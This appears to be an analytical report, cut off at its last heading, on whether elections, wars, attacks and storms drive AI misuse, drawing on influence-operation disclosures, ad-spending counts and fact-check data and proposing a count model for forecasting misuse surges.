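More than 100 national elections were due to take place in 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes how people misused AI around these elections to run financial scams, keep voters at home, and spread disinformation sophisticated enough to be harder to debunk. It adds that some political parties made matters worse, as did people who planted false material for chatbots to pick up.

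The election calendar probably predicts some kinds of misuse much better than others. Many election scams are likely to be re-themed misuse. An election gives fraudsters a well-known face and a topical story, but they could have used a storm or a tax refund instead. Attempts to suppress voting, such as messages giving the wrong polling date, are almost entirely added misuse, because nobody would make them without an election. They are useless once the polls close, and deployers can look up that deadline.

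The security company Check Point found about 1,300 new web addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026, according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Like the FBI's count of Katrina websites, these totals include both honest and fraudulent sites, and many candidates and local groups set up honest ones in January of a midterm year. Before calling this a surge, one would want at least the count for January 2022, the last midterm year, and some check on what the sites were for.

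### What set off the operations that OpenAI exposed

OpenAI's threat reports describe individual operations in enough detail to look for what prompted each one. The June 2025 report had ten case studies, several of them about hacking, scams or fake job applicants. One operation, "Helgoland Bite", was a Russian effort aimed at Germany's 2025 election, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. Another, "High Five", wrote political comments in the Philippines, which held midterm elections that May, so it may also have been aimed at an election.

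Between February and October 2026, OpenAI described nine more influence operations. The last column of this table is an interpretation of its accounts, because OpenAI doesn't sort operations by trigger.

| Operation | Published | Apparent origin | What its timing followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | February | Several countries, including Pakistan | A criminal case in Argentina |
| No Bell | February | Russia | Standing programme on African politics |
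| Fish Food | February | Russia | Standing content farm |
| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi | February | China | Quarrel over her remarks on Inner Mongolia |
| Data Center Bandwagon | June | China | Standing contract work, using local news |
| Tech and Tariffs | June | China | Quarrel over US trade and technology policy |
| International Burke Institute | August | Russia | Standing programme |
| Dark Clark | October | Russia | Standing programme against Ukraine |
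| Bogus Bylines | October | Iran | US–Iran conflict |

None of the nine clearly followed an election, though two came close. The main user behind Fish Food, which supplied posts to the Russian propaganda network Rybar, asked ChatGPT about electoral procedure in Burundi and Cameroon and had it edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently for somewhere in Africa. The user's most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that any of the projects went ahead. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Dark Clark mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but that some of its work seemed intended to influence domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. If Fish Food is typical, operators who do target elections may use a chatbot for planning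 and sales pitches long before the vote, and a deployer that monitors only the last few weeks would miss this.

The Trolling Stone operation coincided with Argentina's legislative elections on October 26, 2025, but nearly all of its content defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader whom Argentine police had arrested months earlier. Some of it attacked the local edition of *Rolling Stone* for calling him an "extravagant guru". The operators registered a set of Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets on October 14 and 15, and on election day, one operator used ChatGPT to edit an article for publication. Anyone comparing these dates with an election calendar would have flagged the operation as election-related.

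Coincidences like this are common because elections are frequent, and an operation with a global audience is always close to one somewhere. With 100 national elections a year across some 195 countries, a randomly chosen date in a randomly chosen country has about a one in twelve chance of falling within 30 days of a national vote. For an operation that targets a dozen countries, the chance that at least one of them is within 30 days of a vote is about two in three.

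An existing organization ran the campaign against Takaichi. In mid-October 2025, after she criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Takaichi had become Japan's prime minister in the meantime, so the change of government may have mattered too. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so her criticism probably gave existing workers a new target. In the terms used for fraud, most of the activity was re-themed, and little or none was added.

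### A test case: Chinese-linked posts about American AI

OpenAI published its findings on the Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs campaigns in June 2026, five months before the midterms. Data Center Bandwagon focused mainly on household electricity bills, which candidates also argue about, so readers could easily take the report to be about election interference.

These operations look more like regular work for a client than efforts aimed at an American election. The operators behind Tech and Tariffs also asked for content in Italian, Japanese and the form of Chinese used in Taiwan, for readers who can't vote in American elections. They wanted cartoons of Trump, who was not on the ballot. The Data Center Bandwagon accounts also harassed Chinese dissidents abroad, and their work reports covered how to keep fake accounts alive long term and prepare backups.

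OpenAI ties the timing to the tariff dispute and, more importantly in its view, to China's planning cycle. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership adopted recommendations for the next five-year plan that made AI a priority, and late that year fake accounts began claiming that ChatGPT had exposed their data. OpenAI sees a precedent in rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China's previous plan made them a priority in 2021, and in 2022 fake accounts attacked three foreign mining companies that threatened China's hold on the market.

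This theory rests on only two cases, and a five-year plan is a very loose predictor because every date falls inside one. The electoral calendar is another possible explanation, since 2022 and 2026 were both midterm years, but the false claims about ChatGPT began about a year before the midterms, which fits the tariff dispute and the plan better. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, since it was one of the targets and depends on new data centres. It still put the activity in the lowest category of the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

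The operations from August and October seem no more focused on elections. The International Burke Institute was a fake think tank whose website dated from February 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the institute rated countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia, and that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled came from elsewhere on the internet. In the Bogus Bylines operation, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the US–Iran conflict between July 2025 and October 2026. Posts increased after war broke out between the two countries in 2026, according to the AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). If that is right, the war affected this operation more than any election did.

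### The 2026 midterms

At least one foreign fake did appear at a key point in the election calendar. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The people asking about Talarico were not misusing the tools, so a deployer monitoring user requests for misuse would have missed the problem.

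Far more of the AI-made political content came from American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running list of ads made or altered with AI and published it several times during the campaign. The table also includes a post-election count by Poynter, a journalism institute.

| Date of count | AI-made ads identified | Spending on them |
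|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 election cycle | – | $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million |
| November 2026, after the vote | – | $187 million |

The May and September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The 2024 and October figures come from *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), a summary of the project's work by Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives Poynter's total, which is more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount.

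Spending sped up as the vote approached. It took about 14 weeks to grow from $20 million to $80 million, and less than seven to add the next $57 million. But campaigns buy most of their advertising in the autumn with or without AI, so the useful figure would be AI's monthly share of all political advertising. The 3,000-fold increase since 2024 is even less informative about elections, because it compares one election with another, starts from almost nothing, and mostly reflects two years of better and cheaper video tools.

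Ad spending is also a poor guide to a deployer's traffic, because most of the money pays for airtime. If each of the 220 ads took 500 requests to make, which is a guess, the total would be 110,000 requests over the whole campaign. The deployer in the earlier example, which handles a million requests a day, would process that many in under three hours.

The counting method could exaggerate the trend as well. Wesleyan's researchers found ads through news reports, disclaimers in the ads, and staff who watched for AI imagery. Reporters write more about campaign ads in October than in May, so some of the growth may come from increased news coverage. The researchers also call their totals an undercount, because AI use is often impossible to detect.

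Most of these ads were probably lawful. In September, 69% of the ads on Wesleyan's list, accounting for 78% of the spending, carried no disclaimer about AI. By October, more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. No federal law requires a disclaimer. Two of the project's directors, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws, under which many ads need not mention AI. Most people would not call it misuse if a campaign used AI to draw a sunset behind its candidate and didn't disclose it.

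Some ads used AI for much more than sunsets. Xinhua describes one that showed a fake Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Many deployers would count that as misuse under their rules even where the law allows it. The published totals combine ads like this with ads that show an AI-made sunset, so deployers can't use them to work out what share of ads showed a real person doing something they never did, or whether that share grew towards the vote.

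In September, 80% of the ads came from Republican candidates or groups supporting them, and 11% came from the Democratic side. In Poynter's later count, 90% came from Republican-affiliated groups. A deployer that had treated the growth as a surge in misuse and blocked all AI-made campaign ads would have restricted Republicans far more than Democrats.

### Whether companies find more because they look harder

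Elections have the most predictable dates of any trigger. The case for expecting more misuse around those dates rests on false voting information, fakes like the Talarico video, and the campaigns that Russia, Iran and China all ran around the last presidential election. A sceptic would answer that companies, governments and journalists all look hardest for misuse just before a vote and publish what they find, so election misuse would appear to surge even if it were constant.

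Four weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI published *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). It wrote that strong defences were "particularly important" in a year of global elections, and announced that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. OpenAI did not say that all of them concerned elections, but SAN's *OpenAI: Cyber actors exploiting ChatGPT to influence elections* reported them as more than 20 attempts to influence elections worldwide.

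A company's published cases can double around an election even if the number of influence operations stays the same. Suppose 50 operations are active every month, and a team of investigators finds 4% of them, or two a month. If the company doubles the team for an election and the larger team finds 8%, it will report four a month.

OpenAI's 2026 reports are some evidence against the strongest version of the suspicion. OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* on October 8, less than four weeks before the midterms, when a case about them would have drawn the most attention, but neither operation in it was about the midterms. That doesn't prove there was nothing to find. The Chinese user who planned the campaign against Takaichi described a programme that runs Chinese models on its own computers, where no American company can see what it does.

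The effort put into finding influence operations can fall as well as rise. Sources in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that cooperation on election threats between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening before the 2026 midterms. If officials report fewer foreign operations for 2026 than for 2024, this weaker cooperation may be the reason. A full official account could also take a while. The intelligence agencies finished their review of the 2024 election in 2025, but its conclusions reached the press only in September 2026.

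On balance, the election calendar seems a good guide to when people will ask about voting and when some kinds of deception, such as false polling dates, become worth attempting. It doesn't predict state influence operations well, because most seem to run all year and change subject with the news. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes company threat reports as only a "glimpse" of foreign tactics. The reports' publication dates are also misleading about when operations began. OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute 18 months after its website appeared, and the Iranian journalists 15 months after their first article.

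A deployer can do better with its own logs if it dates each operation by its first known activity and checks a random sample of requests the same way all year, so that extra effort before an election doesn't change the count. The sample has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misuse from 0.1% to 0.2% of requests, the deployer would need to check about 23,500 requests in an ordinary period and as many before the election.

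## What AI-made fakes did after wars, attacks and riots

Deployers know election dates in advance, but they learn of a war or a terrorist attack when everyone else does. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday, February 28, 2026. In *'Narrative war'*, a report for the news agency AFP, Chopra (2026) found that by the following Wednesday, old videos, video game footage and AI-made combat scenes were circulating as pictures of the war. In *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, a New York Times article, Thompson (2026) counted more than 110 different AI-made images and videos about the war in its first two weeks.

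That is about eight a day. Even if the newspaper found only one in every hundred fakes, the true number would be around 800 a day across all AI companies, fewer than the 1,000 daily misuse attempts at the single invented deployer described earlier. People often need several tries to get a convincing picture, so the number of requests would be higher. Still, a war can fill social media with fakes without noticeably raising any one company's total misuse count.

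### Demand for news and the supply of facts

After an attack, people immediately want to know who did it and whether they are in danger. Reliable answers take longer because police have to identify a suspect and reporters have to check footage. Until then, people who see false content have little reliable information to compare it with.

ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly demand for fact-checking rises. ASL19, which publishes the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, counted how often X's chatbot, Grok, mentioned the site in replies to users. There were 3 mentions on the day before the war, 147 on the first day and 214 on the second. Almost two-thirds of the 560 mentions recorded by the ceasefire on April 8 came in those first two days. Over the whole 40 days, Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations, or 2.3 a day, and no newsroom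 can increase its output fiftyfold overnight to match such a surge. The mentions are a rough measure of demand, since they also depend on which sources Grok drew on.

Governments can make real footage scarcer, which may help fakes spread. AI-made videos were among the most widespread false stories in Europe during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, according to *Israel-Iran war* (2025) by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that collects figures from fact-checkers. EDMO thinks cheap and realistic video tools were probably the main cause, but that a shortage of real footage may have contributed, because Israel had asked people not to share pictures of the areas hit.

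False content also earns money. X pays some users based on how many people see their posts, and AI-made videos of invented attacks drew millions of views in the first two weeks of the 2026 war, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. X said within days that it would temporarily stop paying accounts that posted such footage without a label, as 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* reported.

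Both incentives were present in Southport, a town in northwest England where an attacker murdered three girls in July 2024. According to News Sniffer's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK*, an account called Europe Invasion soon falsely claimed that the suspect was "alleged to be a Muslim immigrant", and a false name also circulated. Days of rioting followed, with attacks on migrant communities. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) quotes a parliamentary inquiry that said the lack of facts about the suspect had "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". It also describes AI-made songs that urged people to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker, and AI-made pictures of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims.

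The songs and pictures are clear cases of AI misuse, but AI's part in spreading the false name is harder to judge. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports that the name first appeared on Channel3Now, a website set up through a provider that advertises AI-written content to people "seeking passive income". Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute also found that AI had been used to repackage articles to make them look more credible. But the rumour didn't need AI to start, because anyone could have posted a false name on an ordinary website.

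When a driver later rammed his car into the crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, police quickly described the suspect as a 53-year-old white British man. The Turing researchers believe this helped to prevent unrest, News Sniffer reports. The contrast with the earlier incident fits the idea of an information gap, but these are only two incidents, and three children had died in the earlier one. The Liverpool statement also contradicted the rumour, and a quick statement would presumably have calmed fewer people if the suspect had been an immigrant.

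### What X's Community Notes recorded

X lets volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and X's algorithm infers their viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes. The note appears on the post only if enough people with different viewpoints find it helpful. More than 90% of notes never appear, according to a study cited by Daily Sabah (2026). But X releases the data on all of them, so researchers can count what volunteers objected to, including in notes that never appeared.

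Brookings searched the notes for 29 terms related to AI, such as "deepfake", "AI-generated" and "ChatGPT". It found more than 5,000 matching notes from the first few weeks of the war on Iran, when the number reached its highest level since generative AI tools became widely available. The number had also risen earlier, after the terrorist attack on Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025 and after violence linked to immigration enforcement in Minnesota. Around the 2024 US election, 1.5% of all notes mentioned AI, compared with about 7–8% in the two months before Brookings published its analysis.

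The number of notes about AI surged, but their share of all notes may hardly have changed. Brookings was writing during the war, which reached a ceasefire in less than six weeks, so the two months at 7–8% must include a few weeks before the war. If the share was about the same before and after February 28, the rate ratio was close to 1. The war would then have led volunteers to write more notes of every kind, with notes about AI growing in proportion, much as British shopping fraud grew in line with online shopping during COVID-19. Rounding could hide a modest effect, since an increase from 7% to 8% is a rise of one-seventh. Weekly shares for February and March would show whether there was one.

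The upward trend also makes it hard to tell whether the other two events, Bondi and Minnesota, caused surges. The series has grown about fivefold in a year and a half, so almost any large event would coincide with a new high. Attributing a surge to either event would require a baseline that accounts for this trend, and Brookings gives no separate figures for either.

The notes also reflect suspicion of AI use, and Brookings warns that a mention of AI doesn't mean anyone used it. Its search terms include "bot" and "bots", which would catch complaints about automated accounts, and "palm", "Claude" and "Gemini", which are names of AI products but have other common meanings. A note explaining that a video is not AI-made would also count. These errors inflate the number of notes counted more than its growth, unless wars also bring more accusations that opponents are bots, which seems likely.

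In March 2026, people shared real footage of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, falsely claiming that it was AI-made and proved he was dead, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). Chatbots made the confusion worse. After a missile killed 160 children and five staff at a school in Minab, Iran, Grok told some users that genuine footage of the destruction came from Pakistan or Afghanistan, but in other replies it cited Factnameh's findings, which had traced key footage to the school.

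Who writes the notes has also changed. AI programs wrote about 23% of the notes that X published in early February 2026, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*. A program can write far more notes in a crisis than a volunteer can, so part of any later rise in the count could come from more note-writing rather than more fakes.

### The same months in European fact-checks

EDMO's figures are a partial check on the notes because professional fact-checkers, unlike X's volunteers, normally investigate a claim before they publish. Each month EDMO asks its members, usually 30 to 40 organizations, how many articles they published and how many dealt with AI-made content.

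| Month | Fact-checks | On AI-made content | Share | Prominent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% | Israel–Iran war |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% | – |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | Bondi Beach, Christmas markets |
| January 2026 | – | – | 20% | Venezuela, Greenland |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% | Winter Olympics, Epstein files |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% | War on Iran |
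| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% | Hungarian election, Moon mission |

The October figures come from NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025), which summarizes EDMO's data. The number of articles about AI-made content rose by 60% between February and March, when the war began. But fact-checkers also published 35% more articles overall, so the share about AI-made content rose by a factor of only 1.2. That share had been just as high in January, before the war, though January was also a month of crises according to the title of EDMO's brief, *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026). EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) describes a steady increase over the last months of 2025.

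The April drop is the best sign that events matter, since a trend driven only by better tools should have kept rising. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the lack of major crises may explain the drop, but so may OpenAI's decision to discontinue Sora, its video-making app. If Sora's closure was the main cause, one deployer's decision reduced the fakes more than the end of the fighting did.

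These numbers can't show whether the total amount of false content rose, because fact-checkers have limited staff, who move to the next subject when one fades. Articles about the war fell from 665 in March to 174 in April, yet the total number of articles fell by less than 3%. At most about half of the March articles about the war dealt with AI-made content, since only 338 articles that month did, and some of those were about other subjects.

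### What a count of fifteen crises can prove

The Turing Institute identified at least 15 major crises with AI-related "information threats" between July 2024 and December 2025, including Southport and Bondi, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. The term covers deepfakes, networks of AI-run accounts, and false material planted to corrupt the data that AI models learn from. The researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident, as Horton (2026) describes in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*.

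After the Bondi attack, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network shared an AI-made picture that made a real survivor appear to be faking his injuries. Stockwell writes that it drew more than 10 million views and fed a conspiracy theory that Israeli intelligence had staged the attack. Grok wrongly told users that the picture was authentic, one of several errors that led the researchers to propose that chatbots carry warnings during live incidents. False claims about the attackers' identity were among the four most widespread false stories in the EU that month. One such claim, that an attacker was an Israeli citizen, could have spread just as well without AI.

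The count shows that AI-made fakes can follow very different kinds of crisis. It also gives deployers specific requests to test their models on, such as a song that urges people to hunt down a minority, or a picture of a named survivor putting on fake wounds. But it leaves out crises where no such fakes appeared, so it can't show how often they follow one. The share would be three-quarters if there were 20 comparable crises in those 18 months, but one in ten if there were 150. The institute's earlier study of elections was more informative on this point because it also counted elections without AI interference.

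Even a complete list of crises would need to be compared with big news events that weren't crises. EDMO's *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news* (2026) reports that AI-made fakes also followed the Winter Olympics and the release of documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In April 2026, when the Iran war was still the most common subject of European fact-checks, AI-made images of NASA's Artemis II Moon mission were among the four most widespread false stories in the EU. These fakes may follow any big story. As the tools get cheaper, every crisis will eventually have at least one fake and so qualify for a list that requires only one.

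A fairer test would choose the crises before looking for fakes, for example by taking every attack that killed ten or more people. Researchers would use the same method to search the week after each attack and weeks when another story, such as a sports final, received about as much coverage.

### How much harm the fakes could do

Most AI-made fakes probably do little damage. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed 112 pieces of content that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had examined between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 66 (58.9%) had no or very limited potential to cause substantive consequences. For 24 of these, the evidence suggested that too few people believed the claim. Another 19 concerned trivial subjects, and 17 were only narrowly inaccurate. In the remaining six, the people who believed the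 claim lacked the means or the motive to act on it.

The other 46 could plausibly have contributed to harms such as unrest, fraud losses or damage to health. The researchers judged this potential for harm using a model that Cunliffe-Jones had developed earlier, and the figure is not a count of people harmed.

The sample isn't random, because fact-checkers prefer claims that have spread widely or could hurt someone. The harmless share of all AI-made fakes is therefore probably higher than 58.9%. It is also unclear how many of the 112 were AI-made. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in 33 cases and almost certain in 13 more. In the rest, it called AI's role likely or possible, or did not assess the likelihood.

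The study covers 15 months of ordinary politics as well as crises, so it can't show whether fakes are more dangerous just after an attack, though they may well be. A picture of an angry crowd that people would ignore in a quiet week might help start a riot the night after a murder. Deployers who count fakes without considering how much harm each could do would treat the Southport songs and a silly picture of a politician as equal, and would probably find many more silly pictures.

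### How soon fakes appear, how long they last and who makes them

False claims about the Southport suspect appeared soon after news of the attack broke, and Grok's mentions of Factnameh jumped on the day of the first strikes on Iran. A deployer that needed two days to start watching for war-related fakes would have missed the hours when people were most anxious for news.

Interest in a particular event then fades quickly. The Iran war was the subject of 39% of European fact-checks in March 2026, 11% in April and 3% in May, according to EDMO's briefs, the last of which is *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026). The number of articles about the war fell by about three-quarters each month. EDMO attributes the April drop to the media partly turning to other subjects. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026)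 reports that by September, AI-made content about floods in Nepal and Tibet was among the five most widespread false stories in Europe.

Nobody appears to have traced a representative sample of crisis fakes to their makers, so any estimate of the shares made by state operators, people seeking income and ordinary users is a guess. *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that networks linked to Iran's government produced most of the AI-made videos of the 2026 war. Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), is a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran. The evidence that Iran made some of the videos is firmer. Brookings cites a report that traced one campaign to the regime through identical videos and captions that accounts posted at coordinated times.

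The Israeli Internet Association analyzed 592 fact-checks from 23 countries on the June 2025 war and found that 90% of the AI-made items served Iran's side, according to The Jerusalem Post. That figure doesn't support FDD's view, because it measures which side an item served, regardless of who made it. A video of Tel Aviv in ruins serves Iran whether it came from an Iranian agency or from someone who wanted views. The same analysis found that more than 70% of the false content was real footage out of context and only about a fifth was AI-made, so AI companies could have done nothing about most of it.

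The best figure on people seeking income comes from the Liverpool car ramming. Stockwell writes that inauthentic accounts that seemed to be after advertising revenue posted 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker. The figure covers only one rumour about one incident, and much of the speculation may have been plain text that needed no AI.

Ordinary users are the hardest group to count because many of them mean well. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, amateur detectives used AI tools to sharpen the blurry pictures of the suspect that the FBI had released. The tools added false details, and some versions changed the shape of his face and his shirt, which could have led people to accuse the wrong man. Each request would have looked to the company running the tool like an attempt to improve a bad photograph.

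## Forecasting a surge from an event calendar

Deployers can estimate how much misuse each coming event might bring by combining a list of those events with their own logs, which outsiders lack. None of the evidence above gives them a figure they can use directly in a staffing plan.

### The calendar

For each event on the list, the deployer should record the date, the location, the languages people will use, the kinds of misuse to expect, and when that misuse is likely to start and stop. A calendar for 2027 might include the entries below. The last two columns are judgments based on past events.

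| Event | When | Place and languages | Likely misuse | Start and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax season | January to April 15 | United States; English, Spanish | Fake tax-agency messages, identity theft | From the opening of filing, about 12 weeks |
| French presidential election | Spring | France; French | False voting information, fakes of candidates | Last weeks before each round, ending when polls close |
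| Major Atlantic hurricane | June to November, with a probability for each month | Caribbean, US coasts; English, Spanish, Haitian Creole | Fake appeals, theft of aid, contractor fraud | Days before landfall for appeals; months for the rest |
| Attack on civilians | No date, only a yearly probability | Anywhere; local language and English | False claims about suspects, faked scenes | Within hours, for about a week |
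| Launch of an image-editing feature | The deployer sets it | Wherever the feature is on sale; all languages | Sexualized edits of real people | From launch or later, until safeguards change |

The hurricane needs three entries because the kinds of misuse it is likely to prompt start and end at different times. The calendar should also include some big events that nobody expects to raise misuse, such as the solar eclipse of August 2, 2027. If recorded misuse also surges around the eclipse, the deployer is probably measuring public attention or its own staff's attention.

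For events without a date, it is better to estimate the probability of the event separately from the size of the surge. If a major storm has a 20% chance of happening in September and would raise misuse by 50%, the average increase is 10%, but the actual increase will be either zero or 50%. Hiring 10% more reviewers would provide too many without a storm and too few with one. An agreement with reviewers who can come in at short notice would suit both cases.

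### A model for the count

To estimate the size, a deployer can use a standard model from public health:

log(expected misuse) = log(total use) + *a* + *b* × time + season + *c* × event

*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) is a step-by-step guide to models of this kind. The logarithms are natural, and the model uses them because the effects multiply. If use doubles and a storm raises the misuse rate by half, the deployer should expect three times as many attempts.

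Statisticians call log(total use) an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so the model assumes that misuse doubles when use doubles. *Application of improved harmonic Poisson segmented regression model* uses the same term, with population in place of use, to model kala-azar, a disease spread by sandflies. The assumption could fail for an AI company whose new users differ from its old ones. It held fairly well in fraud data, where Raval and Rosenbaum estimated the coefficient on population and got 1.07 for metropolitan areas and 1.23 for states, neither statistically distinguishable from 1.

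The constant *a* sets the ordinary misuse rate, and *b* captures slow changes, such as scammers gradually adopting AI. The season term allows for differences between months, and a daily model also needs a term for the day of the week. A deployer with only a year of logs can't separate season from trend, because the logs cover each month only once.

The event variable is 1 during the event and 0 otherwise, so *c* is the change in log misuse associated with the event when the other terms are held constant. The deployer raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power *c* to get the rate ratio. The invented storm day described earlier had a rate ratio of 1.5, so *c* would be the natural log of 1.5, or about 0.405.

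Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate their guide with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart problems, they estimated 11% fewer admissions than expected (a ratio of 0.89). They could detect such a small change because each month had 600 to 1,100 admissions and the ban stayed in force. Few trigger events last long enough for their effects to be estimated as clearly.

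An event term can take different shapes. A ban that stays in force suggests a permanent step down, while fake donation appeals call for a temporary jump and contractor fraud calls for a slow rise after a delay. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the shape beforehand from what is known about the mechanism, because an analyst who tries several shapes and keeps the one that fits best will often find an effect in random noise.

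Misuse data is noisy, and attempts are more clustered than the simplest version of the model, Poisson regression, assumes. If attempts arrived independently, as they do in that model, a deployer that averages 1,000 a day would see between about 940 and 1,060 on 19 days out of 20. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined 50,041 public conversations on X in which Grok had made an image, and confirmed 1,526 in which it had produced a sexualized picture of a real person on request. Nine users accounted for a fifth of those cases. If one such user has a busy week, the rise can look like the effect of an event. A negative binomial model, which allows for more variation than Poisson, gives more realistic margins of error, and counting accounts as well as requests would show whether a few people caused the rise.

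### The same model on real attacks

*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) applied a negative binomial model to DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022, police seized dozens of websites that sold these attacks, and a second round of seizures followed. The model included trend and season but not total use, so the results compare the number of attacks with the expected number. This table converts the model's coefficients into ratios for attacks that use UDP, a common internet protocol. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

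| Source of attack counts | First takedown | Second takedown | Christmas 2021, before either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 0.61* | 1.27 | 0.63* |
| AmpPot | 0.57* | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| Netscout | 0.84* | 1.03 | 0.82* |

The takedown probably reduced attacks, since visits to the seized sites dropped by 80–90% and one of the three sources shows no similar fall the Christmas before, in 2021. But the size of the effect is much less certain than the asterisks suggest. In the other two sources, attacks fell about as much in 2021, when there was no takedown, so the falls of 16–43% in the first column may not all be due to the police. The researchers also tried different start and end dates for the takedown effects and judged them partly by fit, which makes a significant result easier to find.

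Forecasting from a single earlier event can mislead. Anyone who had used the first takedown to predict the effect of the second would have expected a clear drop, but the second column shows no statistically significant drop in any of the three sources.

### Five invented storms

Suppose, as an invented example, that a deployer has fitted the model to its logs and found rate ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 2.0, 0.9 and 1.4 for its last five major storms. Because the effects multiply, the deployer should use the geometric mean, which it gets by averaging the natural logarithms of the ratios and exponentiating the result. The average logarithm is 0.256, so the typical storm had a rate ratio of about 1.29.

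It would be a mistake to tell the reviewers to expect 29% more misuse. The logs have a standard deviation of 0.297, and a forecast for a single new storm has to allow both for that variation and for the uncertainty in an average of only five. The 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next storm's ratio 19 times out of 20, is

0.256 ± 2.78 × 0.297 × √(1 + 1/5)

where 2.78 is the multiplier for a sample of five. In logs that runs from −0.65 to 1.16, which converts to rate ratios of about 0.5 to 3.2. For a deployer with 1,000 attempts on an ordinary day and no change in total use, the next storm could bring anything from about 520 to 3,190 a day.

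Under the same assumptions (mainly that the logs follow a bell curve and the next storm resembles the last five), the misuse rate has about a three in four chance of rising and about a one in eight chance of at least doubling. Those odds justify having extra reviewers on call and tested examples of storm scams ready, but they are too uncertain to support a confident forecast.

Even with data from twenty storms, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 2.4 if the spread stayed the same, because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between storms. To narrow it further, the deployer would have to find out why one storm had a ratio of 2.0 and another 0.9. The number of homes damaged or the amount of federal aid on offer might explain the difference.

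The workload also depends on total use, which needs its own forecast. If the storm brings 20% more requests, the central estimate rises from 1,290 attempts to about 1,550.

### Growth, detection and overlapping events

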